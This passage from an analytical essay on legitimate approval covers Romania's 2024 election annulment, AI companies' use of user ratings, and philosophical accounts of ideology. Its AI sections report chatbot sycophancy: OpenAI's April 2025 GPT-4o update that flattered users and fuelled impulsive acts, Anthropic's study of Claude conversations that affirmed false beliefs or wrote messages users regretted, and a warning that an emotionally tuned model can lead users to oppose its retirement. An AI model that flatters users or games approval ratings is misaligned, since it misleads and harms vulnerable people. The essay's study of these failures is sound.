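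On 27 November 2026 Dan said in Brussels that Russian influence was not the reason the election had been annulled. After an uproar, he issued a clarification. *Nicușor Dan revine și clarifică declarația privind rolul Rusiei la anularea alegerilor* (Cistelican, 2026) quotes it at length. His point was strictly legal. The judges had not mentioned Russian influence in their reasons, and when they discussed the opaque use of digital technology, they did not consider it relevant whether a state was behind it. Dan still maintained that Russia had tried to manipulate the election, as part of a campaign against Romania going back at least ten years.

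Cristi Danileț, a former judge, accused Dan of adding to the confusion (Tescan, 2026, *Cristi Danileț îl critică pe Nicușor Dan după declarațiile despre alegerile prezidențiale*). But Dan seems to be right about the text of the decision. The Venice Commission also noticed that it does not explicitly mention foreign influence, although the judges referred to Romania's sovereignty and relied on notes from the foreign intelligence service, among others. The confusion began on the day of the ruling, when Ciolacu told the public that Russian interference had "blatantly distorted" the results.

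If the legal grounds were undeclared spending and unlabelled advertising, the case does not depend on whether the money was Russian or Romanian. Snoop's report therefore does not refute the judges, but the prosecutors' evidence about Russia also does not make up for any weakness in their findings on spending. Dan defended the ruling by saying that two of its three grounds were obvious at the time and that the third was confirmed later, when TikTok reported that 27,000 accounts had acted in coordination. By his own account, the judges had only "serious indications" of the third ground when they ruled. The commission asks for clearly established facts, and a court cannot rely on evidence it hopes will emerge after the ruling.

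### Broken rules and voters' minds

A defender of the Romanian judges can say that they punished a breach of the rules without judging anyone's reasons for voting. Some annulments fit this description. In 2016 Austria's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential run-off, partly because officials had mishandled postal votes. The mistakes affected about 78,000 votes, more than twice the winner's lead of 31,000, and the court did not need to ask why those people had voted as they did. Similarly, a judge needs no opinion of a candidate's supporters to establish from bank records that the candidate hid his spending.

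The judge then has to ask whether the breach may have changed the result. This is harder to establish for campaign offences than for mishandled ballots, because officials can't count the votes a video won as they can count postal votes. She has to estimate how people would have voted if the video had carried a label or if nobody had paid for it. This is a limited judgement about voters, since it concerns how many would have voted differently, not whether they chose well. Both sides can contest it with polls and viewing figures.

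She would go much further if she held that people who chose Georgescu after seeing the hidden promotion had not really chosen him. The Romanian judges did not say this, but they came closer to it than they needed to by writing about manipulation of the vote without estimating its extent. They may have thought that the promotion had reached very many people, which an expert could check. Or they may have thought that anyone it reached could no longer choose freely, but that reasoning would allow a court to discount almost any vote cast after a successful advertising campaign.

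Parliament could make even the estimate unnecessary by passing a law under which any candidate who hid more than, for example, €100,000 of spending lost his place, whatever the money had achieved. Judges would need only the accounts. But they would sometimes have to cancel millions of votes over a breach that changed nothing, and the Venice Commission warns that annulling elections for minor misconduct of this kind can undermine trust in the courts and lower turnout. A rival could also get a candidate disqualified by secretly paying for videos that praised that candidate. The commission therefore wants judges to consider whether online support is part of the candidate's own campaign, and the National Liberals' videos suggest that this can be hard to establish.

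A judge who annuls an election over a breach of campaign rules still has to consider the voters. But she can limit herself to estimating how many of them the breach affected, and publish that estimate, without judging why they voted as they did.

### A rerun without the winner

The judges respected the no-transfer argument by ordering a new election, which left the choice of president to voters. In March 2025, however, the electoral bureau rejected Georgescu's candidacy for the rerun, and the Constitutional Court upheld the decision. The bureau reasoned that he had broken the rules of the first election and so failed in his duty to defend democracy. Prosecutors had opened a criminal case against him in February, but no court had convicted him. The judges had made their ruling of 6 December in two days without hearing him, and it now helped keep him off the ballot.

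Other countries have usually let candidates stand again after an annulled election. A 2009 Venice Commission survey found that most of its members allowed this even when the candidate's own violations had led to the annulment, although a criminal conviction can make someone ineligible. Ukraine's Supreme Court annulled a run-off in 2004 after finding widespread fraud in favour of Viktor Yanukovych, who stood in the repeat and lost. In Austria both finalists stood again, and the original winner, Alexander Van der Bellen, won by a larger margin. Voters in both countries could therefore confirm or reverse their earlier result, but Romanians could not.

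One argument for barring Georgescu from the May rerun is that, if illegal promotion had made him famous, he would still have had that advantage. The commission says that the authorities should make sure the original problem does not recur. But by May voters also knew about the promotion, and his opponents had had five months to remind them of it, so barring him protected voters from a choice they were much better placed to make than in the first election.

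George Simion, the leader of the far-right party AUR, campaigned in the rerun with Georgescu's support and said he wanted to make Georgescu prime minister. On 4 May 2025 Simion won the first round with 41%, more than the 37% that he and Georgescu had won together in November. Some of his voters were probably protesting against the annulment, but the result still makes it hard to believe that a month of hidden TikTok promotion had created most of the November vote. On 18 May Simion lost the run-off to Dan, then the mayor of Bucharest, by 46.4% to 53.6%, on a much higher turnout than in November. A majority therefore rejected a candidate with similar politics to Georgescu's, but nobody knows whether it would have rejected Georgescu himself.

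The court ruled that the outgoing president, Klaus Iohannis, would stay in office until his successor was sworn in, although his term was due to end in December. He resigned in February as opposition parties tried to remove him, and the president of the Senate took over.

### Two years later

Soon after the ruling, the polling company IRES found that 62% of respondents thought it a bad decision. Most of them cannot have voted for Georgescu, who had won less than a quarter of the vote. Distrust of the ruling therefore went far beyond his supporters, although this does not show that the judges misread the law.

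Georgescu remained popular after his exclusion. In a CURS poll of January 2026 he was the most trusted politician, at 36%, ahead of Simion at 32% and Dan at 31%. Respondents could trust several politicians, so this figure is not comparable with his share of the vote. An INSCOP survey put AUR at around 38% of voting intentions. INSCOP also found that trust in the presidency fell from nearly 35% in July 2025 to about 28% in January 2026. The annulment is unlikely to be the only cause, since the government was also raising taxes and cutting spending to reduce the largest budget deficit in the European Union. But the annulment gave Georgescu and AUR a powerful grievance. He says he is the rightful president, and the party calls the annulment a "state coup".

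Luciana Alexandra Ghica, a political scientist at the University of Bucharest, told the Green European Journal that the people most exposed to such claims have "limited digital and functional literacy" and rely heavily on social media. She may be right about that, but it would be a mistake to explain opposition to the ruling this way, because constitutional lawyers also objected to it.

Dan has promised since his election to publish a detailed account of the annulment. He first suggested a date in January 2026, then officials pointed to the end of April, and by 27 November it had still not appeared. AUR meanwhile presented its own 432-page report, and Dan replied the next morning (Coșlea, 2026, *Replica lui Nicușor Dan la raportul AUR privind anularea alegerilor prezidențiale*). On 3 December, he said that his report would detail Georgescu's connections with Russia (Ionescu and Dinu, 2026,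 *Nicușor Dan*). The Green European Journal wants it above all to explain why nothing milder than annulment would have been enough. But if Dan is right that the judges did not act because of Russia, an account of Russia's operations cannot provide that explanation, which the judges should have given when they cancelled the vote in December 2024.

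## When AI companies doubt their users' approval

Romania's judges had to decide once whether nine million votes should stand. Chatbot companies face a smaller version of this decision all the time, because they have to decide how much weight to give what users say they like. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both use people's approval to train their models, and both have found that people sometimes approve of answers that may be bad for them.

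### How a rating changes a model

Developers train a language model on a very large amount of text, then adjust how it behaves. In one common method, the model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system grades them, and the developers update the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score can combine signals such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, which they show by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Developers may also train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which answers people will prefer, and use its predictions as the score.

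Suppose people show a chatbot their business plans and rate its replies. Candid replies get a thumbs-up 60% of the time, and replies that call the plan brilliant get one 75% of the time. Training on these ratings will make the chatbot call more plans brilliant, whether or not they are. This can happen even if nobody at the company wants it. The users don't have to be foolish either, because they rate the reply before they can know whether the plan will fail. Researchers call this sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as winning approval by exploiting the quirks of the people who judge the answers, without making the answers better.

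A thumbs-up is much less than a vote because it records a user's reaction to an answer, usually with no other answer for comparison, and the user isn't deciding how the chatbot should treat everyone else. A company that gives ratings less weight in training therefore takes no power away from its users. But the reasoning behind Williams's critical theory principle does apply to a company that cites good ratings as proof that its chatbot is good for people. If the company trained the chatbot to earn those ratings, they are weak evidence that it is good for them.

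### The flattering update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

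Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model "felt" slightly off. The small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and the company released it on that basis. It later called this the wrong decision, writing that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". It also promised to block future releases based on its testers' doubts, even when trials with users went well.

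The testers were raising a suspicion that the company could have checked, even if letting a few insiders overrule the people who use the product sounds like rule by Dahl's guardians. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process at the time but has since added one. Users' complaints in the days after the release also helped persuade the company to withdraw it. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That remedy requires the company to ask users again after they have seen how the advice turned out, but it does not require anyone to know better than they do.

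### What Claude's users approved of

The April update was a single faulty release. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma and McCain, who worked at Anthropic, and their colleagues looked for related problems in ordinary use of Claude. They studied 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025.

They call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgements do not reflect her own values, or her actions do not fit those values. A chatbot can therefore disempower someone in three ways. It can distort beliefs, for example by telling a frightened man that he is right about the plot against him. It can distort value judgements, for example by calling a woman's partner "toxic" when she has not worked out what she wants from the relationship. And it can distort actions, for example by writing the message that ends the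 relationship, which she then sends word for word.

A transcript seldom shows what a person's values are, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for distortion. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out plainly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest as showing no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each kind of distortion. On a test set, more than 95% of Opus's grades were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard for a four-level scale, because it counts Opus's "mild" as agreeing with a human's "moderate".

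Severe cases were rare. Opus found severe potential for distorting reality in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,100 of the 1.5 million, and the other two kinds were rarer still. But at a rate of 0.076%, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

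To find out whether users minded, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average, and the pattern was similar across topics.

The comparison is limited because few people rate their conversations, and those who do may be unusual. They also rated whole conversations, so nobody knows whether the same user would have preferred a less obliging reply. Still, if people had noticed and disliked these features, the ratings should have been lower.

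A conversation with potential for harm may do none, so it would be a mistake to conclude that Anthropic's users like being harmed. Only 0.048% of the 1.5 million conversations showed signs that Claude had actually distorted someone's beliefs, and 0.018% showed signs that it had distorted someone's actions. No distorted value judgements were detected. These figures are probably too low, since people who regret a message don't always return to tell the chatbot.

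### Regret and the wish to defer

In conversations where harm seemed to have occurred, users who had acted or judged against their own values gave far fewer thumbs-up than average. Some had sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had written, then returned with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Users who had adopted false beliefs, however, still gave above-average ratings.

Opus often identified these cases by the user's regret, and people who say they regret a conversation tend to rate it badly, so the low ratings don't prove that people generally withdraw their approval once they see what has happened. The result shows that some users changed their minds, but not how many of the others would if they thought about it longer.

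The high ratings for false beliefs are harder to interpret. A man who thanks Claude for confirming that his family is spying on him approves because he believes what Claude told him. His rating is poor evidence that the answer was good, just as a convert's testimony is poor evidence about the recruiters who deceived him. But someone still has to establish separately that the belief is false. Opus saw only the transcript, so a few of the people it classed as deluded may really have had relatives who were spying on them.

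Sharma and colleagues suggest two explanations for the high ratings of the flagged conversations. Training on short-term preferences may reward chatbots for pleasing people in ways that harm those people's longer-term interests. Or the ratings may reflect "a robust human desire to defer". A woman who asks Claude to write a difficult letter to her sister may know exactly what she is handing over and be glad to be rid of it. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone is not in itself disempowering, and that adults sometimes choose relationships in which they give up authority. Yet one of their examples of severe disempowerment potential is a user who says "I only trust your ethical guidance", which a parishioner might also say to a priest after years of thought.

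Transcripts cannot show which explanation is right, because a user who has thought about her dependence and accepts it may write the same words as one who has never considered it. Sharma and colleagues recommend interviewing users and following them over many conversations. A company could also test for reflective endorsement by asking people about a conversation a month later, after telling them why it was flagged.

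It also matters how much the ratings influence training. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 invented prompts chosen to tempt Claude into taking over a user's judgement. They generated 32 answers to each prompt and had the preference model pick the best. The answers it picked took over the user's judgement about as often as answers picked at random. The preference model therefore neither favoured such answers, as users apparently did, nor discouraged them.

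### The dispute over GPT-4o

Unlike the users in Anthropic's research, who gave their approval with a click, OpenAI's users organised to keep a model they liked. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025, and most users lost access to it immediately. At the launch, OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy. Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored the model for paying customers. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement.

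In September some users noticed that another model was answering when they had chosen GPT-4o. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that OpenAI was testing a system that could switch individual messages to a different model when a conversation turned to "sensitive and emotional topics" (quoted in Willison, 2025). ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked, he said.

In November a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as "roon" wrote on X that "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon." "Aligned" here means behaving as its developers intend and in people's interests. The post was one employee's opinion, not company policy, but to people who described GPT-4o as a friend, it was also a wish for that friend to die. The post later disappeared, but *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) quotes it from a copy made at the time.

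On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored the model in August because some customers needed more time and preferred its "conversational style and warmth". The company said it had since improved the personality of newer models and given users controls for warmth and enthusiasm. It also said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

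That figure makes demand look smaller than it was. OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying customers, so most of the users counted could not have chosen it. And with several hundred million users, even 0.1% is probably several hundred thousand people. Two weeks was short notice for them after Altman's promise. Business and education customers could keep the model in their customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* show that when the company announced further retirements in May, it gave users 30 days' notice for one model and 90 for another.

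### What the protesters wanted

Some of the protesters described themselves as lonely people who had fallen in love with a machine, but others objected for practical reasons. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts from the nine days around the August removal of GPT-4o. About 27% expressed an attachment to the model. One user had named their companion Rui and wrote that "without the 4o, he's not Rui". About 13% described practical dependence, including a user who had relied on the model as a partner in a creative business and got no warning of the removal.

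Other posts were about choice. One compared OpenAI to a "tyrant parent" who takes away a child's plate and says, "No, you don't know what you want. I know what you want!" This complaint resembles the criticism of the "real" self associated with Berlin. Lai used word lists to test whether complaints about lost choice went together with talk of rights. Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 28% also used the language of rights, consent or fair procedure, compared with 15% of the rest. The share was 52% among posts that described the change as "forced" or "imposed", though there were only 31 of these. Complaints about lost choice did not go together with expressions of grief in the same way.

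Wu's study is much larger, covering 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. About 23,000 gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o, and a post could count under two headings. Trust and the continuity of a relationship appeared in 37% of these posts, the model's style in 31%, users' rights and the legitimacy of the decision in 29%, and the lack of an adequate replacement in 28%. Among posts that made a specific demand, more asked OpenAI to explain itself and take responsibility (46%) than asked it to keep or restore the model (42%). About 13% objected to how other people portrayed GPT-4o's users, for example as addicted or deluded.

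Neither study can show what GPT-4o's users in general thought. People who were glad to see the model go had no reason to post under #keep4o, and a few enthusiasts can write many of a hashtag's posts. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts, and Wu's came from 6,270 accounts that averaged almost ten posts each. People on X also write for an audience and may exaggerate their grief or their principles. Wu used another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the posts, and had so far checked only how it classified the protesters' reasons, using one human coder and a sample of 200 posts. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the general finding that the protesters had several different reasons.

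That finding matters because of a charge some people made against the movement. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If so, the protest was itself a product of the model's influence. This may be true of some users, and the ratings OpenAI had used in training make it more plausible. But a business owner's complaint about having no warning would be just as reasonable if she had never felt anything for GPT-4o. A critic who treats every protest as a symptom of attachment also leaves users no way to object.

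### The safety case

OpenAI had serious reasons to worry about GPT-4o, regardless of what its users said. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, then around 1.2 million of about 800 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The same share showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

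Psychiatrists and psychologists compared answers from GPT-4o and an updated GPT-5 in difficult conversations. They found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model when users talked about suicide or self-harm, 42% fewer when users seemed emotionally dependent, and 39% fewer in other mental health conversations. The clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, and OpenAI had chosen conversations that were likely to go wrong. But the new model did better in all three groups, so disagreement among the clinicians is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

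The people at greatest risk may also be the least able to choose well. Someone in a manic episode may love a chatbot that calls his plans inspired, and someone dependent on a model will want to keep it. If OpenAI leaves the choice to them, it knows roughly what they will choose and that some will come to harm. It cannot wait for them to judge the model on reflection, because illness may have damaged their ability to reflect, and some may not live long enough. OpenAI is also responsible for the product it made. Like a carmaker that knows its old model has worse brakes, it cannot use its customers' approval to excuse a danger it knows about.

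This is a strong argument for treating people differently when there is evidence that they are in danger. Doing so would resemble the California court's exception for gravely disabled people, and users might well accept such a rule in advance for their own worst moments. Such a rule also need not lower approval much. OpenAI reports that in tests on everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference for or against "safety summaries", which help its models recognise dangers that emerge over time.

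The argument is a weaker defence of how OpenAI treated everybody else. "Sensitive and emotional topics" covers far more than emergencies. A widow who wants to talk about her husband may be grieving in a healthy way, and the September system could switch her to a different model mid-conversation without telling her unless she asked. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February, it cited low usage and better successors, not safety. In the same announcement it promised a version of ChatGPT based on "treating adults like adults". The safety evidence may have influenced the decision, but users could only respond to the reasons the company gave.

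Keeman and Keeman, of the company Keido Labs, tried to test the protesters' claim that newer models had lost their empathy. They ran 14 scripted emotional conversations five times each on three models, and an AI judge scored the answers from 1 to 10. GPT-4o averaged 8.73 for empathy and GPT-5-mini 8.83, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-5-mini was better at detecting a crisis (9.20 against 8.41), and much better early in a conversation with a child who was self-harming. But it was somewhat worse at avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 against 9.70).

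The crisis scores support OpenAI's case, but the empathy scores do not show that users imagined the change. All three models scored close to the maximum, so the scale may have missed differences that people noticed. The test also used GPT-5-mini, a smaller model than the GPT-5 that many protesters were complaining about. OpenAI acknowledged that customers preferred GPT-4o's warmth and changed later models in response. When people say a conversation feels colder but an AI judge's scores don't reflect this, the judge may be measuring something else.

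### What the developers' rules say

Both companies publish documents that set out how their models should treat people. In its new constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude not to flatter people and not to encourage them to rely on it when this is against their genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person "would endorse" it "on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares whether the person has other support. Anthropic also recognises users' right to make decisions about their own lives.

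OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy. In October 2025 the company made some of its goals more explicit. ChatGPT should support and respect users' real-world relationships, avoid affirming groundless beliefs that may be connected with mental distress, and watch for indirect signs of suicidal thoughts. Under the Model Spec, ChatGPT should also point out when a request seems to conflict with a user's longer-term goals, then leave the decision to the user.

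Anthropic and OpenAI treat reliance on chatbots differently. Suppose a man prefers his chatbot to other people, has thought about this for years, and is happy with it. By Anthropic's test his reliance is acceptable, because he endorses it on reflection. His choice fits less well with OpenAI's concern for real-world relationships. In a sample reply published by OpenAI, ChatGPT tells a user who would rather talk to it than to real people that "you deserve connection with others too". OpenAI starts from a view of what is good for people, though a modest one that most people share.

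But Anthropic's test is about what a person *would* endorse, and Claude has to guess this in the middle of a conversation. Berlin warned against treating what someone would choose as what he actually chooses. The danger is small when Claude only decides whether to add a coding lesson to its answer. It grows if Claude holds back something that a person has clearly asked for, because Claude has concluded that she would not want it if she thought harder. OpenAI's rule about long-term goals is safer here, since the user hears the concern and then decides. (Neither document shows how the models behave in practice. The Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied took place before Anthropic published the new constitution.)

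A company can avoid much of the guesswork by asking its users. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, distinguishes "consented guidance" from "technocratic imposition". In consented guidance, users authorise a chatbot to help them live by their own longer-term goals. In technocratic imposition, somebody else sets or enforces those goals. For example, a user might switch on a setting that makes the chatbot warn her when she has asked it to settle five quarrels in a week. She could hardly call the warning paternalistic, because she asked for it and could switch it off.

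### Customers and citizens

A company can change its product against its users' wishes without claiming, as a vanguard does, to know what they truly want. OpenAI says it retired GPT-4o because few people used it and newer models were better. A bus company might drop a quiet route for similar reasons. The September switching was closer to what a vanguard does, because OpenAI decided that a different model would serve people better in conversations for which they had chosen GPT-4o. That is paternalism, and whether it is justified depends on how much danger the user is in.

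Voters have a right to choose their government, so a court that cancels their votes takes away something that belongs to them. Nobody has a right to have OpenAI run GPT-4o forever, but the company's customers can still expect it to keep its promises, give honest reasons and tell them which model is answering. Many of the demands in Wu's sample were of this kind, and OpenAI could have met most of them without keeping the model.

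Users can leave a company, while citizens usually can't leave their government. Lai explains the protest with the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "exit" (going elsewhere) and "voice" (staying to complain). People use their voice more when leaving is hard. Only about 2% of the posts that Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives. A user whose companion existed only in GPT-4o could not get him back by subscribing to another company's chatbot, and her loss may be as painful as she says. But OpenAI does not have the power over her that a government has, which can tax or imprison her however little she uses its services.

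A company's reasons for changing a model are more believable when the change goes against its commercial interest. People tend to use a chatbot more if they like it, so a company that makes its model less flattering risks losing money, which supports its claim to be acting for its users' good. Retiring an old model, by contrast, saves the company effort. OpenAI acknowledged this when it said that retiring models let it concentrate on the ones most people use. Outsiders have more cause to ask for evidence when a company cites safety for a change that also suits it commercially. They should be just as wary when a company defends a flattering chatbot by saying that its users love it.

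The comparison with citizens becomes much closer when a chatbot influences what the public believes. How warmly ChatGPT talks to a user is mostly that user's business, and a company can let her decide once it has told her the risks. But how it answers questions about a referendum also affects people who have never used it and cannot opt out of the result. The persuasion experiments showed that a conversation with a chatbot can move opinions considerably. Owning the model would not give a company the right to retrain it to talk users out of political views the company considered manipulated, and neither would high ratings from the users it had converted.

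In its first notice about the flattering update, OpenAI said it was exploring ways to bring "broader, democratic feedback" into ChatGPT's default behaviour. In the dispute over GPT-4o, users mostly had to protest to be heard, which worked in August and failed in February. OpenAI could have found out what users wanted in a better way, by offering a random sample of them, including those who did not pay, both GPT-4o and its successor for a few months. It could then have told them what the clinicians had found and asked which model they wanted to keep. The answer would have shown how many people still wanted GPT-4o once they knew its faults, without obliging OpenAI to keep running it.

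## Who may judge that a belief was produced illegitimately

Before anyone reruns a vote or changes a chatbot, someone has to decide that people's approval came about in the wrong way. Suppose an engineer examines the government's chatbot and concludes that it manipulated voters. She grew up among civil liberties lawyers, reads two opposition newspapers, and would lose friends if she publicly supported the emergency powers. If the voters' beliefs are suspect because of what shaped them, her own seem suspect for the same reason.

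### The critic has a background too

The Hungarian-born sociologist Karl Mannheim made this problem famous in *Ideology and Utopia* (1929). He distinguished a "particular" conception of ideology, which concerns a specific claim, from a "total" conception, which concerns a group's whole outlook. For example, a critic uses the particular conception when she points out that a factory owner who calls wages fair has money at stake, and moves to the total conception if she argues that his entire way of thinking reflects his place in society.

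Max Horkheimer's *A New Concept of Ideology* (1930) reports Mannheim's view that the total conception of ideology first appeared in the Marxist idea of class consciousness. But Marxists looked for class-bound error only among their opponents. Mannheim thought a consistent analyst must have the courage to examine her own outlook in the same way.

Once a critic applies her analysis of how beliefs are produced to her own beliefs, it is no longer clear why anyone should believe that analysis. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz called this "Mannheim's Paradox" in *Ideology as a Cultural System*. He also quoted a joke about how people usually avoid it: "I have a social philosophy; you have political opinions; he has an ideology."

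According to *Précis of Mannheim's Ideology and Utopia*, Mannheim thought investigators could achieve a kind of objectivity by making explicit the unconscious biases behind their work. He also put his hopes in intellectuals. Marada (1994) explains in *Intellectuals and Ideology* that Mannheim saw them as "free-floating", or socially unattached, and so able to combine the partial views of competing groups.

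Neither answer is enough. An investigator can admit only the biases she has noticed, and intellectuals have interests of their own, including an interest in a society that needs intellectuals to settle its disputes. Someone would also have to choose the intellectuals, the same problem Dahl raised about guardians. Geertz reports that Mannheim ended up with a relativism he found uncomfortable.

### A bad origin does not make a belief false

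The paradox is less damaging than it looks, because it assumes that a belief with a social cause must be unreliable. This is the genetic fallacy again, since a belief can have a bad origin and still be true. Michael Rosen, in *On Voluntary Servitude and the Theory of Ideology*, imagines a society without astronomy whose members correctly believe that the earth orbits the sun. Their only reason is that they see their king in the sun and themselves in the earth. A critic who showed that this is a terrible reason would still be wrong to conclude that the sun goes round the earth.

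The engineer's upbringing likewise does not make her finding false. A better test is whether she would have reached the same conclusion if it had been false. Williams's instructors fail this test, because they would have taught that the system was just whether or not it was. A doctor who learned at medical school that smoking causes cancer passes, since medical schools would probably have taught something else if the evidence had pointed the other way. The engineer's finding depends on how the assistant behaved, as well as on her politics, if she ran a check that could have cleared it. If she would have reported a slant whatever the check showed, her report is no evidence of one.

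### What entitles an observer to think she sees better

Critics of the theory of ideology have long asked what entitles a theorist to assume that he stands on "the vantage-point of truth and enlightenment" and knows better than other people what they ought to think. Rosen rejects most of the theory, but he thinks this objection does not defeat it.

Rosen accepts that interests can distort people's thinking, but he doesn't think we need a view from outside all interests to discover that they have done so. He thinks the question of who may judge that a belief was produced illegitimately gets much of its force from a misleading picture, which he calls a philosophical myth. In this picture, everyone sees the world through concepts that work like distorting spectacles nobody can take off, so only someone with a specially privileged view could correct anyone else.

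Rosen's best argument is that we already make such judgements about ourselves. A woman may decide, a week after a quarrel, that she was wrong to feel insulted, because she has since learned what her friend meant. She doesn't need a privileged view of reality to do this. If she can correct herself, other people can sometimes correct her too. But Rosen adds that nothing guarantees they will be right, and that anyone who makes such a judgement has to justify it, especially when it is about someone else.

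This makes the entitlement to judge depend on the evidence in each case. An accountant may say that a company's books are wrong once she has found the missing payment. Her qualifications are a reason to let her examine the books, but they are not evidence of an error. Likewise, even if the engineer has exposed many slanted chatbots, she needs evidence about the voters in question before she may say that their beliefs were produced illegitimately.

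### Haslanger on consciousness raising

People who share a grievance sometimes work out a justification together. In the women's movement, consciousness-raising groups met to compare their experiences and often came to see their situation in a new way. Haslanger (2020), in *Political Epistemology and Social Critique*, asks when we should trust the new outlook. Such a change can feel like waking up, but that feeling does not show that the outlook is accurate.

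Haslanger describes a process that often begins with a "gut refusal" to go along with some practice. By itself, this refusal may only express displeasure, like a child's objection to bedtime. The person therefore asks others in her position whether the same thing happens to them. Together they try to find out whether she is overreacting, whether one badly behaved individual is to blame, or whether people treat them this way because of the group they belong to. They may need to meet without the people who have power over them, and they must guard against bias and differences of power among themselves. They then propose a cause, test it against the best available social science, and revise it if necessary. They make a moral claim against others only after these steps.

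One of her examples is the Combahee River Collective, a group of Black feminists who began meeting in 1974. They discovered that other people had considered all of them ugly because they were clever, and they coined the term "smart-ugly". Any one of them might have taken the insult as a fact about her own looks, but learning that the others had experienced the same thing gave her a reason to suspect a pattern.

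Haslanger also describes a high school in Maryland where boys had made a list rating girls' looks to two decimal places. The school gave one boy detention and considered the matter closed. Forty girls protested, and at a meeting several of them described the list and other harassment they had experienced. The boy responsible later said that such talk had seemed so normal that making a list did not seem terrible. But Haslanger separates *justifying* a complaint from getting other people to see that it is justified, so the girls' complaint would have been just as sound if the boy had learned nothing.

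The obvious objection is that misguided groups can do many of the same things. Parents who oppose vaccination compare stories about their children, meet away from doctors, invent new terms and feel that they have seen through a lie. Haslanger raises this case herself, along with that of neo-Nazis. She answers that such groups fail when they test their hypotheses. Other people need not honour a demand that rests on claims the evidence refutes, even if the group never accepts the refutation.

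Testing claims against evidence works well for vaccines, because researchers can compare vaccinated and unvaccinated children. It works less well when social scientists disagree or when a dispute is mainly about values. Haslanger accepts that some claims of misguided groups may be impossible to refute with evidence, and that her argument is "seriously incomplete" without criteria of objectivity. A misguided group can also consult only its own experts and declare that its hypothesis passed the test. So outsiders need to be able to repeat the test, and the group can't be the one to judge the result.

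Even a group that meets all of Haslanger's conditions gains only a pro tanto claim, which others must weigh against competing claims in a democratic process, and the group may still lose the vote. Her account is therefore compatible with the no-transfer argument, since being right about an injustice does not entitle the group to decide the remedy.

### What a sound charge needs

These arguments suggest four requirements for anyone who says that manipulation produced an approval. One is to name a mechanism, saying who did what to whom and how it changed people's minds. "The designers tried two wordings and kept the one that raised approval" names a mechanism that an investigator can check, unlike "The system conditioned them." Rosen explains the need for a mechanism by comparison with biology. Biologists can say that giraffes have long necks because long necks help them reach leaves, since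 natural selection explains how a useful feature spreads. Marxists say that people hold certain beliefs because those beliefs keep society stable, but Rosen finds nothing comparable to explain how a society produces the beliefs it needs. Pointing to rulers who control schools and newspapers is a start, but as Kogelmann argued, it does not yet explain why people believe what they read.

The critic also needs evidence that does not depend on her dislike of the belief. Rosen describes an argument without such evidence: our society is oppressive, its members accept it, and so they must suffer from false consciousness. Someone who reasons this way uses her own verdict on the society as evidence about other people's minds. The engineer can check herself by asking whether she would find the same records convincing if the assistant had argued against the extension.

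One way to reduce this danger is to judge people by their own aims rather than by a theory of what is good for them, a contrast McCoy (2014) draws in *"False Consciousness" and Democracy*, a draft conference paper. A theory modest enough for most citizens to accept will rarely settle how they should vote, and many will reasonably reject one that does. A critic who starts from people's own aims needs only to show that what they support will frustrate those aims. She can interview them about their reasons, give some of them relevant facts and see whether their preferences change, or compare well-informed and poorly informed members of the same group.

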